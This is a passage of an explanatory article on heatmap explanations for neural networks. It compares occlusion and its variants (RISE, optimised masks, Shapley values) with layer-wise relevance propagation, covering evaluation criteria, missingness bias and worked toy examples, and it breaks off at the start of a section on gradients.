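# Occlusion-based explanations, their weaknesses beside propagation methods, and what removal tests can show

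## What a heatmap explanation is and how one is judged

A heatmap explanation is a coloured overlay on an image or a text that marks the parts a machine-learning model relied on for one output. People who build or audit neural networks use heatmaps because nobody can tell how a network reached a decision by reading its millions of learned parameters. In medical diagnosis, a standard example, tissue images contain artefacts unrelated to disease, caused by poor image quality or careless annotation. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) warn in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* that a network trained on limited data may come to depend on these artefacts. A heatmap concentrated on an artefact would reveal the fault before a hospital relied on the network.

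There are dozens of methods for computing heatmaps, and they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of importance and 0 means no relation. Occlusion, one of the oldest and simplest methods, ranks near the top on some of the tests researchers use to choose between methods and much lower on others.

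### Scores, probabilities and relevance

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. It receives the input as a list of numbers (for an image, the pixel values) and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. A logit can be any real number and can be read as the amount of evidence for its class. A last step, the softmax, raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives positive probabilities that add up to one. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives three examples from VGG-16, an image network of the mid-2010s that distinguishes 1,000 classes. The network classified a photograph of a dog as "greyhound" with a probability of 35%, a bowl of ramen as "soup bowl" with 50%, and an octopus, wrongly, as "eel" with 70%.

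A heatmap explains one of these numbers. Researchers use both logits and probabilities, and the choice can change the result. Suppose three classes have logits of 2, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Suppose also that covering a part of the picture that was evidence only for the second class lowers that class's logit to −1. The first class's logit is still 2, but its probability rises to about 84%. The covered part was therefore irrelevant to the first class if we measure by the logit, but evidence against it if we measure by the probability.

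The relevance of an input feature is the number that an explanation assigns to it for one output of the model. Samek and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that predicts the strength of concrete from its ingredients and age. For a sample that the network predicted would be weak, the explanation attributed the prediction to little cement and a below-average age, partly offset by a large amount of blast furnace slag. Relevance therefore has a sign, since a feature can count for or against a prediction. The features are pixels or patches in an image and words in a text. A heatmap shows all their relevances at once, usually with red for evidence in favour of the class and blue for evidence against it.

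Relevance has more than one reasonable definition, even for the simplest model. For a score that is a weighted sum of two features, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, one definition uses each feature's weight as its relevance, since the weight measures how strongly the score reacts to that feature. Another multiplies the weight by the feature's distance from a reference value, so a feature with a huge weight gets no relevance if it is at the reference value. Both definitions describe the model correctly, but they measure different things.

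In a deep network, the gradient, which measures how the score reacts to each pixel, is also unstable. When Samek and colleagues fed VGG-16 successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, the gradient of the "barbell" score fluctuated far faster than the score did. Much of the work on heatmaps aims for a steadier explanation, and two families of methods matter here. The first changes the input and records how the output changes. Occlusion, the simplest of these methods, covers one part of the input at a time and takes the fall in the output as that part's relevance. The second family, propagation methods, works backwards through the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), for example, starts from the output score and distributes it layer by layer until it reaches the pixels.

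### Why there is no correct heatmap to compare with

One can check a classifier by comparing its answers with the correct labels. Heatmaps rarely come with a correct answer, because writing one down would take an expert who already understood how the network decides. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) conclude in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that people who understood the model that well would not need the explanation. A person can outline a dog in a photograph to show where it is, but Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) point out in *SVD-Fusion CAM* that the network may use evidence outside the outline.

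Molnar's bowl of ramen shows how little one can tell about an explanation by looking at it. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, highlighted the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks. Grad-CAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer, highlighted the egg region and the upper part of the bowl. The network could have recognised a soup bowl from either set of regions. For the greyhound, Grad-CAM marked a book near the dog and left the dog out, which looks like a mistake by either Grad-CAM or the network. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, explains that an odd heatmap can come from a bad explanation of a sound model or a good explanation of a faulty one. A sensible heatmap can mean that both are fine, or that both are faulty and their errors cancel.

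Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the worst case may be a plausible but unfaithful explanation. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but wrong account of what the prediction is based on. They also warn against taking users' success as proof of faithfulness. If a system highlighted random content words when the model was right and random punctuation when it was wrong, its users would soon make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

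In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared heatmaps for Inception v3, an image network, with the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes of colour and involves no trained model. Some of the heatmaps looked strikingly similar to that output. They then replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular variant of the gradient, did not change. Maps from integrated gradients, which sums gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one, still showed the outline of the bird in the picture, although their ranking of pixels by signed relevance lost all resemblance to the original almost at once. In both cases, looking at the maps was a poor way to judge them. It is less clear how much these results prove against particular methods. In *Revisiting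 Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) ran their own experiments on simple tasks and concluded that some of the failures may be artefacts of the tasks Adebayo and colleagues had chosen.

A more recent experiment, *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026), measured the plausibility of heatmaps separately from the behaviour of the networks. It pasted pictures of clothes onto photographic backgrounds and planted shortcuts in the training data: a coloured square in the corner, a background that went with the type of garment, or a tint over the whole image. Networks were then trained with an added penalty that pushed the heatmap towards the garment. The share of relevance on the garment rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer helped rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on cut-out garments,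 which removed the shortcut without targeting the heatmap, raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Occlusion maps were harder to improve with the penalty than gradient maps, presumably because the penalty acted on gradients. The reverse case also occurred, since a heatmap concentrated on the corner square looks implausible but can be an accurate account of a network that depends on the square.

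The definition of faithfulness leaves room for different measures, and the choice of measure can affect which explanation is judged better. Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 90% probability of being negative: 60 points because it contains "dreadful" and "awful", either of which would be enough, and 30 points because it contains "slow". One explanation picks out "dreadful" and another picks out "slow". A common measure called sufficiency tests what happens when only the chosen word is kept. The first explanation scores better on it, since "dreadful" alone gives 60% and "slow" alone gives 30%. The second scores better on comprehensiveness, another common measure, which tests what happens when the chosen word is deleted. Deleting "slow" lowers the probability by 30 points, but deleting "dreadful" changes nothing because "awful" is still there. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show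 in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that these two measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order, and that each can also conflict with a third standard measure, which checks how well the relevances predict the change in the score when the input is perturbed.

### The criteria that took the place of a correct answer

Without correct heatmaps, researchers test for properties that a good one ought to have. There are a great many such tests. The *Unifying VXAI* review collected 362 publications that propose or use them and sorted the tests into 41 groups. For a comparison of occlusion with propagation methods, seven criteria cover most of the ground:

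- Effect of removal: grey out the pixels with the highest relevance for "greyhound", and the probability of "greyhound" should fall quickly.
- Agreement with a known answer: if a network has learned to recognise cars by a white square planted in the corner, the heatmap should mark the square.
- Localisation: most of the relevance for "dog" should lie inside a box that a person has drawn round the dog.
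- Robustness to small changes: if a photograph changes too little for anyone to notice, and the prediction stays the same, the heatmap should stay much the same too.
- Dependence on the model's weights: if random numbers replace everything the network has learned, the heatmap should change completely.
- Readability: a doctor can take in three clear patches on a scan more easily than thousands of scattered specks.
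- Cost: a method that runs the network hundreds of times per image may be fine for one scan and hopeless for a million.

None of these is as reliable as a correct answer would be. The white square example comes from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Its network scored 98% with the square present and 63% without it, so it had clearly learned the shortcut. On images with the square, the peak of a plain gradient map fell on it 96% of the time, and the peak of a Grad-CAM map 100% of the time. On images without the square, the peaks fell in the same place 56% and 92% of the time. The book interprets the 92% as a sign that the network still relies on that corner. That may be right, but the corner no longer contained the square, so those maps could also be counted as wrong. Planting a feature settles little beyond what the heatmap should show when the feature is present.

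Localisation scores need to be compared with chance. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of video classifiers on clips in which annotators had marked when a given step of a procedure takes place. The frame ranked highest by a version of LRP fell inside the marked interval in 47% to 50% of clips, depending on the size of the model, compared with 44% to 52% for a random map. Removal tests have a milder form of this problem. In the same study, a control map that always marked the centre of the frame scored about half as high as integrated gradients on one of three datasets, though far less than half as high on the other two. Objects tend to be in the middle of the picture, so marking the centre can raise a map's score even if the map contains no information about the network.

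The criteria can also conflict, as can different tests of the same criterion. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, applied two faithfulness measures to three explanation methods on a network that recognised handwritten digits. The plain gradient came first on one measure and last on the other. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) reports no consensus in the literature on which property matters most. In the comparison by Samek and colleagues, occlusion gave the simplest heatmaps of the three methods tested but was also the slowest.

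Counting how many tests each method wins can mislead, because some tests favour a method by construction. Sarpong and Commey give the example of checking whether the relevances add up to the output being explained, or to its difference from a reference output. Methods designed to share out that quantity pass automatically. LRP is one of them, apart from some leakage in practice, and occlusion is not. Removal tests may favour occlusion in the same way. An occlusion map records how far the output falls when a part of the input is removed. Pixel flipping, the best-known removal test, removes the parts that a heatmap ranks highest and records how far the output falls. When occlusion does well on it, the map may have captured what the network relies on, or the test may only have repeated the measurement that produced the map.

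## How an occlusion map is computed

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, introduced the procedure that later papers call occlusion. They wanted to know whether an image classifier relies on the object in a photograph or on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across a picture and, at each position, recorded the probability their 1,000-class network gave the correct class and which class was most probable. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the most probable class became "tennis ball".

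Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network does locate objects, although they showed maps for only three pictures. In one of the other two, a picture of a car, the strongest feature in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering, but the probability of the correct class depended most on a wheel. In the other, which showed several objects, the strongest feature responded to faces, but the probability depended on a dog.

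Zeiler and Fergus's paper was mainly about a different technique, which projects activity inside the network back onto the pixels. They also used the grey square to check those projections. When they covered the region that a projection had marked, the activity dropped. Occlusion was therefore used from the beginning both as an explanation and as a test of other explanations.

### From patches to relevances

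Zeiler and Fergus plotted the probability itself against the position of the square, so low values marked the important places. Later versions compute a relevance for every feature. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026), in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, set out the whole procedure for networks that recognise disturbances in mains voltage:

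1. Run the model on the complete input x and record its output for the class of interest, f(x).
2. Place a window over the first part of the input and overwrite the features inside it with the replacement value.
3. Run the model again and compute R = f(x) − f(x with the patch replaced).
4. Move the window by a fixed step, called the stride, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until it reaches the end of the input.
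5. Give each feature the average R of all the windows that covered it.

Their input is a waveform, so the window moves along one dimension. On an image it moves along two, and the rest of the procedure is the same. R is positive if removing the patch lowers the output and negative if removing it raises the output.

As an example, a row of five pixels has brightness x = (0, 1, 3, 1, 0), and the model is f(x) = max(0, x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3). The model adds the three middle pixels, subtracts a threshold of 3, and outputs zero if the result is negative. For this input the output is 5 − 3 = 2.

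We now cover one pixel at a time with zero. Covering pixel 2 or pixel 4 lowers the output from 2 to 1, so each has a relevance of 1. Covering pixel 3 leaves a sum of 2, which is below the threshold, so the output falls to zero and the relevance is 2. Covering pixel 1 or pixel 5 makes no difference. The map is (0, 1, 2, 1, 0), which adds up to 4, twice the output it is supposed to explain. The total is too high because each removal starts from the complete picture, so the same units of output can be counted more than once.

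With windows of two pixels and a stride of one, there are four positions, and the output falls by 1, 2, 2 and 1. Averaging the drops from the windows that cover each pixel gives (1, 1.5, 2, 1.5, 1). The output doesn't depend on pixels 1 and 5, but both have a relevance of 1 because each shared a window with a pixel that affects the output. In a photograph, the same effect produces a halo of relevance around an important object.

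The single-pixel version is closely related to the gradient. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call it Occlusion-1 and show that it equals the feature's value multiplied by the average slope of the output as that feature alone grows from zero to its actual value. For example, as pixel 3 brightens from 0 to 3, the output stays at zero for the first third of the way and then rises by 1 for each unit of brightness. The average slope is ⅔, and 3 × ⅔ = 2, as before. The ordinary gradient at the actual input is 1 for each of the three middle pixels, so it does not reflect that the output would stop falling at zero.

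The map also depends on whether f is a logit or a probability. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) compared the two on a photograph whose three highest-scoring classes were all kinds of elephant. The logit maps for the three classes looked alike, since similar features identify every elephant. The probability maps differed, and they showed that the ears separated the winning class from the other two. The logit is therefore better for finding what the network treats as elephant-like, and the probability is better for finding why it chose one species over another.

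Chen and colleagues prefer probabilities because the difference between two probabilities always lies between −1 and 1, which makes it safe to average maps over many versions of a network. Near certainty, however, a large loss of evidence may barely change the probability. Zintgraf and colleagues therefore measure the change in the base-2 logarithm of the odds, where the odds are p/(1 − p). A fall from 99% to 90% and a fall from 55% to 46% are both nine percentage points, but on the logarithmic scale the first is about 3.5 and the second about 0.5.

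Chen and colleagues averaged occlusion maps over several sets of network weights, all plausible given the training data, because an occlusion map describes only one trained network. Another network with the same design and similar accuracy may have a different map. Three of their networks, for example, correctly labelled the same signal as a flicker combined with a sag (a temporary dip in voltage), but their maps differed on whether the flicker, the sag or both had produced the label.

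### Patch size, stride and cost

The model runs once for each position of the window. For a 224 × 224 pixel image and a 32 × 32 pixel patch, a stride of 16 gives (224 − 32)/16 + 1 = 13 positions in each direction, so the map takes 13 × 13 = 169 runs, plus one for the uncovered image. With a stride of 32, the patches don't overlap and the map takes 49 runs. A stride of one takes 37,249 runs, and covering each pixel separately takes 50,176.

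The stride affects the values in the map as well as the amount of computation. In the five-pixel example, two-pixel windows with a stride of two fall on pixels 1–2 and 3–4. The map is then (1, 1, 2, 2) with no value for pixel 5, and pixel 4 appears twice as relevant as pixel 2 although the model treats them identically. Overlapping windows reduce these distortions but don't eliminate them. In the 224-pixel image with a stride of 16, most pixels lie under four windows, but a pixel near an edge lies under two and one in a corner under only one, so the values at the border average fewer measurements.

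Patch size affects the map. Ancona and colleagues covered the same photograph with grey squares of different sizes and found that the maps concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large. Zintgraf and colleagues expected that removing a single pixel would not affect a network called AlexNet. It did, but the positive and negative values in the resulting map were hard to interpret. Larger windows made the maps smoother and easier to read, but very large ones made them blurry, so they settled on ten pixels as a compromise.

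Zintgraf and colleagues point out that a coarse map is not just a smoothed version of a fine one. In the five-pixel model, every three-pixel window includes pixel 3, so every position lowers the output by 2 and the map is (2, 2, 2, 2, 2). No smoothing of the finer map (0, 1, 2, 1, 0) that keeps its total would produce this. Because the network is not linear, the effect of removing several features together usually differs from the sum of their separate effects. For this reason, Abhishek and Kamath (2022) warn in *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* that a result holds only for the exact features removed and the exact way of removing them.

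Some recent studies choose the window from knowledge of the data. The voltage signals of Chen and colleagues repeat 50 times a second, and their window of 64 measurements spans one cycle. A stride of 8 gives 73 positions. Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, applied occlusion to a network that detects depression from electrical activity recorded at 19 points on the scalp. Their window covers a quarter of a second on one channel and overlaps the next window by half, so each two-second recording takes 285 runs. They describe the size as a compromise, because a long window hides where the relevant activity is and a short one may not disturb a pattern that is spread over time. A window with a physical meaning, such as one voltage cycle, is harder to find for a photograph, where a 32-pixel square may hold a whole bird or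 part of an ear.

### What to put in the gap

A convolutional network slides small filters over a complete grid of numbers, so the values in an occluded patch must be replaced, not deleted. Zero and grey are the most common replacements, and they can be equivalent. If the average of the training images is subtracted from each input, as in Zeiler and Fergus's network, zero represents an average colour, not black. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a version by Zhou and colleagues that uses random pixel values instead of a grey square. Other options are a blurred copy of the patch and inpainting, in which a second model generates plausible content from the surroundings.

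The table shows what four replacement values do to the five-pixel example, covering one pixel at a time.

| Replacement value | Relevance map | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | (0, 1, 2, 1, 0) | 4 |
| 1 (the average of this image) | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) | 2 |
| 3 (as bright as the brightest pixel) | (0, −2, 0, −2, 0) | −4 |
| Average of the neighbouring pixels | (0, −0.5, 2, −0.5, 0) | 1 |

All four maps are correct accounts of the same model. Pixels 2 and 4 are evidence for the output compared with black, make no difference compared with average brightness, and are evidence against it compared with white. As with any reference value, a feature already at the replacement value gets no relevance. If a network recognises a panda partly by its black ears, covering them with black squares will change the output very little.

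Unlike the toy model, a deep network may behave unpredictably on some inputs. It was trained on photographs, and a photograph with a grey square in it is off-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs the model was trained on. The network's output on such an input may be erratic, so the score could fall either because the patch contained evidence that is now missing or because the square itself disturbed the network. The formula for R does not separate these two causes.

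The square can also add information. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that a fixed colour does not necessarily remove the information it covers, and that a model can base its prediction on the pattern of the covered area. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) give the example of an oval piece of a picture on a plain background, which a classifier may mistake for a balloon whatever the piece contains.

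The most thorough study of this problem is *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022). They blacked out square patches 16 pixels wide in photographs and gave the results to ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. When they blacked out half of each image at random, the model's predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, which look like pictures with black squares in them. It classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the changed predictions had little to do with the original subject. Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias, meaning that the way features are marked as missing pushes the model towards particular outputs.

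Filling the patches with the dataset's average colour, one random colour for each image, or a random colour for each pixel gave similar results. Changing the patch size also made little difference, although the bias was weaker for very large patches. Blur reduced the bias further but did not remove it. A blurred patch may also keep some of its evidence, since Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what was in an image after blurring all of it.

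The bias also affects explanations. LIME blanks out random sets of regions and fits a linear model to the outputs. Jain and colleagues ran it on the same images with eight different replacement colours. For ResNet-50, the top-ranked regions for one colour overlapped with those for another hardly more than randomly chosen regions would.

It is less certain how far these results apply to plain occlusion. LIME blanks out many regions at once, and the predictions shifted to maze and crossword after half the picture had been removed. A single 32-pixel patch covers about 2% of a 224-pixel image, which leaves it much closer to a normal photograph. In a more comparable experiment on a second collection of images, Jain and colleagues blacked out only the people in 21,634 photographs and looked at which other objects a network still detected. The list of other objects changed more for a convolutional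 network than for a vision transformer. Some of that change may be legitimate, since a person is good evidence that a nearby object is a tennis racket. A single patch probably causes the same kind of error on a smaller scale. The error probably varies across the image, since a black square stands out far more on snow than on a dark coat, so it could alter the ranking of regions, whereas a uniform error would only shift the whole map.

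One remedy is to remove the patch altogether. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, turns each into a token (a list of numbers with a label for its position), and can process any number of tokens. Jain and colleagues deleted the tokens of the missing patches, and their network, ViT-S, usually gave its original answer or another reasonable one, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm. Part of the gain came from the type of network, because ViT-S also performed much better than ResNet-50 when they blacked out patches for both. Deleting the tokens instead improved the results further. They also retrained ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches missing, which made its predictions far more stable, but the explanation then describes the retrained network, not the original.

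The other remedy is a more realistic replacement. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* notes that there is no agreement on the best way to erase information and recommends blurring or inpainting. Samek and colleagues also mention inpainting as a way to avoid artefacts. But inpainting can restore the evidence that occlusion was meant to remove. If the rest of the dog is visible, a good inpainting model may replace its face with another dog's face, so the score will hardly change and the face will seem irrelevant.

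The simple replacements remain in use. Both Chen and colleagues and Šarčević and Frid filled the window with zeros in 2026. This is a fairly neutral choice for the scalp recordings, since Šarčević and Frid had rescaled each channel to average zero. In a voltage signal, a full cycle at zero resembles a brief power cut, so the replacement may itself be evidence for some kind of disturbance. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026), a review of work on microscope images of tissue, warns that zeros or solid colours distort the explanation because they leave areas in the slide that do not look like tissue.

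### Variants of occlusion

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 published methods that explain a model by removing features. It distinguishes them by three choices: how to remove a feature, which output to observe, and how to turn the measured effects into a result for each feature. Plain occlusion replaces one feature or patch at a time with a fixed value and measures the effect on the prediction. The other methods each make at least one of these choices differently.

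In text, the two simple methods are to delete a word or to set its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, to zero. Either way, a sentence of 20 words takes 21 runs. Deletion is easier to justify than a grey square, since sentences come in all lengths, but it can still produce unusual inputs. Deleting "not" from "The film was not good" leaves an ordinary sentence with the opposite meaning, but deleting "film" leaves "The was not good", which is not a sentence. Zeroing the embedding keeps the other words in position, but the zeros may not represent any word.

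#### Prediction difference analysis

Prediction difference analysis replaces the fixed value with an average over many possible contents. Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko proposed it in 2008, and Zintgraf and colleagues adapted it to images. The aim is to estimate the probability of class c when the contents of a patch are unknown:

p(c | x without the patch) = Σ p(contents | rest of x) · p(c | x with those contents)

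The sum runs over everything the patch might contain. In practice, Zintgraf and colleagues draw ten samples, run the network on each and average the probabilities. The relevance is the log odds before removal minus the log odds after. They move a ten-pixel window one pixel at a time and average the overlapping results, as in ordinary occlusion. A 224-pixel image requires more than 460,000 runs, and each of their maps took 20 to 70 minutes.

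Zintgraf and colleagues tried two sources for the samples. The first is the same part of other photographs, which gives realistic content that does not fit the scene. The second is a statistical model that takes into account a border of pixels around the patch, so the new content fits its surroundings. With the second source, a patch receives high relevance only if the prediction depends on it and its content cannot be inferred from the surrounding pixels. In the pictures they show, maps from the second source concentrated more on the object, while those from the first marked areas of a saxophone picture that were easy to fill in from neighbouring pixels. They judged this by eye, which does not establish that the second kind of map is more faithful, because a network may well use a stretch of plain wall, and replacing it with similar wall would not reveal that.

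Covert and colleagues defend the second approach on theoretical grounds. They argue that the only way to remove features consistently with the rules of probability is to fill them in according to their probability given the remaining features. Those probabilities are hard to know, and for photographs one can only approximate them. Zintgraf and colleagues used a simple normal distribution over small patches.

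#### Random masks

RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, covers many places at once. It multiplies the image by thousands of random masks, runs the network on each result, and gives a pixel the average score of the images in which it was visible. With N masks M₁ to M_N, the relevance of pixel λ is

S(λ) ≈ 1 / (E[M] · N) · Σ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

Here x ⊙ Mᵢ is the masked image, Mᵢ(λ) is the visibility of pixel λ in mask i, and E[M] is its average visibility. A region gets a high value if the masked images that show it tend to score highly. In one example, the map showed that a black sheep had led ResNet-50 to predict a cow in a flock of sheep.

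To make each mask, Petsiuk and colleagues draw a small grid of zeros and ones, enlarge it to the size of the image with smooth transitions, and shift it by a random distance. The masking adds no sharp edges, although large parts of the image are still dark. They do not switch each pixel on or off separately because scattered changes to single pixels can cause large and misleading swings in the score, and there are far too many such masks to sample well.

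A RISE value means something different from an occlusion value. If each pixel of the five-pixel image has an even chance of being visible, the exact averages are (0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5). The two pixels that the model ignores get 0.5, the average output over all masks. Only the differences between pixels are informative, so a RISE map can rank pixels but cannot show directly that one of them has no influence.

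#### Optimised masks

Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi proposed in 2017 to search for the most effective mask instead of sampling masks at random. The mask m has a value between 0 (fully replaced) and 1 (untouched) for every location. In the version that Jain and colleagues use, the search minimises

λ₁ · (amount removed) + λ₂ · (roughness of the mask) + (score of the class on the masked image)

The first term discourages removing more than necessary, the second discourages scattered specks, and the third rewards a low score. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. In the five-pixel example, without the roughness term, the smallest change that brings the output to zero is dimming pixel 3 from 3 to 1. Pixels 2 and 4 are untouched, so they appear irrelevant, though each had a relevance of 1 under single-pixel occlusion. A later version by Fong and colleagues, which Abhishek and Kamath describe,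 fixes the mask's area in advance and searches for the mask of that size with the greatest effect. Any such search may also find a mask that works because it produces a strange image. When Jain and colleagues applied the method to ResNet-50, its masks were indistinguishable from random ones in their removal test, which they attributed to missingness bias.

#### Shapley values

The five-pixel map added up to 4 because occlusion measures every pixel's effect with all the others in place. Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among its players, avoid this by averaging over all the sets of other features that may be present. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present and the rest have their replacement value. With d features in total, the Shapley value of feature i is

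φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. We can get the same value by starting with no features, adding them one at a time, and averaging over all possible orders how much the output rises when feature i is added. Single-feature occlusion is the term in which S contains all the other features. Its weight is 1/d, or one fifth in the example.

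With zero as the replacement value, pixel 3 adds nothing to the output if it is restored first among the three middle pixels, 1 if second, and 2 if last, so its Shapley value is the average, 1. Pixels 2 and 4 get 0.5 each. The map (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0) adds up to the output, 2. In general, Shapley values add up to the difference between the output for the complete input and the output with everything removed.

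The computation grows quickly, since d features have 2ᵈ subsets. An image divided into only 49 patches has more than 560 trillion subsets. Practical methods such as Kernel SHAP run the model on a sample of subsets and fit a linear model to estimate the Shapley values. Most of these subsets leave out a large part of the picture, so the resulting images are much less like ordinary photographs than an image with one grey square is, and the evidence on missingness bias applies to them more directly.

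Shapley values still depend on what "removed" means. If the replacement value in the example is 1 instead of 0, pixels 2 and 4 never change, and the map becomes (0, 0, 2, 0, 0). This map also adds up to 2, so the total doesn't show which replacement is better. Sarpong and Commey think this definition of absence is often the most consequential choice in the method, and they ask authors to report it along with the map. Filling in missing features independently of the visible ones gives the same result as filling them in to match only if the features are unrelated, which is never true of neighbouring pixels.

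## How propagation methods assign relevance, and where they part from occlusion

Every method in the previous section runs the model on altered inputs, so its results depend on what replaces the missing features. Propagation methods run the network once, on the original input, then work backwards through the calculation that produced the score. Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015, and it is the propagation method researchers most often compare with occlusion.

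### From the output score back to the pixels

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. The most common activation function, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. LRP treats each product of input and weight as that input's contribution to the neuron, and proceeds in four steps:

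1. Run the network on the input and store the activation (the output value) of every neuron.
2. Give the output neuron of the class of interest a relevance equal to its score, and give all other output neurons zero.
3. Divide the relevance of each neuron among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions.
4. Add up the shares that each neuron in the lower layer receives, and repeat step 3 from there until the pixels are reached.

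Samek and colleagues compare this to electric current at a junction. All the relevance that flows into a neuron from above flows out to the layer below. Apart from shares that biases and stabilisers absorb, the relevances in every layer therefore add up to the output score, a property called conservation.

Let aᵢ be the activation of neuron i, wᵢⱼ the weight of its connection to neuron j in the next layer, and bⱼ the bias of neuron j. The basic rule, or LRP-0, is

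Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ, where zⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ

The five-pixel model from the previous section is a single neuron of this kind, with a weight of 1 for each of the three middle pixels and a bias of −3. For the input (0, 1, 3, 1, 0), the middle pixels contribute 1, 3 and 1, and the bias contributes −3. These sum to the output, 2, so each relevance equals the corresponding contribution. The four relevances add up to 2, as conservation requires, but the pixel relevances alone add up to 5. The bias has no inputs to pass its relevance to, so its −3 does not appear in the heatmap.

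The basic rule is unstable when large contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron with a relevance of 0.5 receives contributions of 1 and −0.99, which add up to 0.01. Its two inputs then get relevances of 50 and −49.5. The epsilon rule moves the denominator away from zero by a small constant ε:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

With ε = 0.01, the two relevances halve to 25 and −24.75, and the stabiliser absorbs half of the neuron's relevance. The problem is usually milder in a ReLU network, because this neuron would output only 0.01 and would tend to have little relevance to pass on. A sigmoid, an activation function with outputs between 0 and 1, gives about 0.5 for the same sum. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule produced no meaningful maps for networks with sigmoids, and they suspect that this larger output for a sum near zero is the reason.

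The gamma rule favours positive contributions. It replaces every positive weight w by (1 + γ)w, in both the numerator and the denominator, and leaves negative weights unchanged. With γ = 1, the middle pixels of the example get about 0.57, 1.71 and 0.57, and the bias gets −0.86. As γ grows, the negative bias matters less, and the result approaches that of the α₁β₀ rule, which counts only positive contributions. That rule divides the output of 2 in the proportions 1 : 3 : 1 and gives the pixels 0.4, 1.2 and 0.4.

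Counting only positive contributions makes relevance maps steadier but leaves out evidence against the output. For example, a neuron that computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) outputs 2 for the input (5, 3). Replacing x₂ with zero would raise the output to 5, so occlusion gives x₂ a relevance of −3. The basic rule also gives −3, but the positive-only rule gives zero.

Conservation does not determine which of these rules is right. All the maps above satisfy it, and so would a map that assigned the full output of 2 to the first pixel, which the model ignores. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, also require the division to approximate the original function's behaviour as closely as possible. This rules out the map that credits the ignored pixel, but does not settle which of the others is right. In practice, people choose rules by layer and type of data. Samek and colleagues recommend the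 gamma rule for the lower convolutional layers of image networks and the basic or epsilon rule elsewhere. For convolutional networks that process text, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, report that the epsilon rule with a small ε works well.

The choice of starting score matters too, as it does for occlusion. Samek and colleagues ran LRP on a photograph of a railway passenger car and a locomotive. When they started from the logit for "passenger car", both vehicles received positive relevance. When they started instead from the log-odds, rewritten as an extra network layer, the locomotive's relevance became negative, because evidence for "locomotive" lowers the probability of "passenger car".

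### Gradients, and the case where all the methods agree

Two simpler methods also use a backward pass. Gradient × input multiplies each feature by the slope of the output with respect to that feature:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

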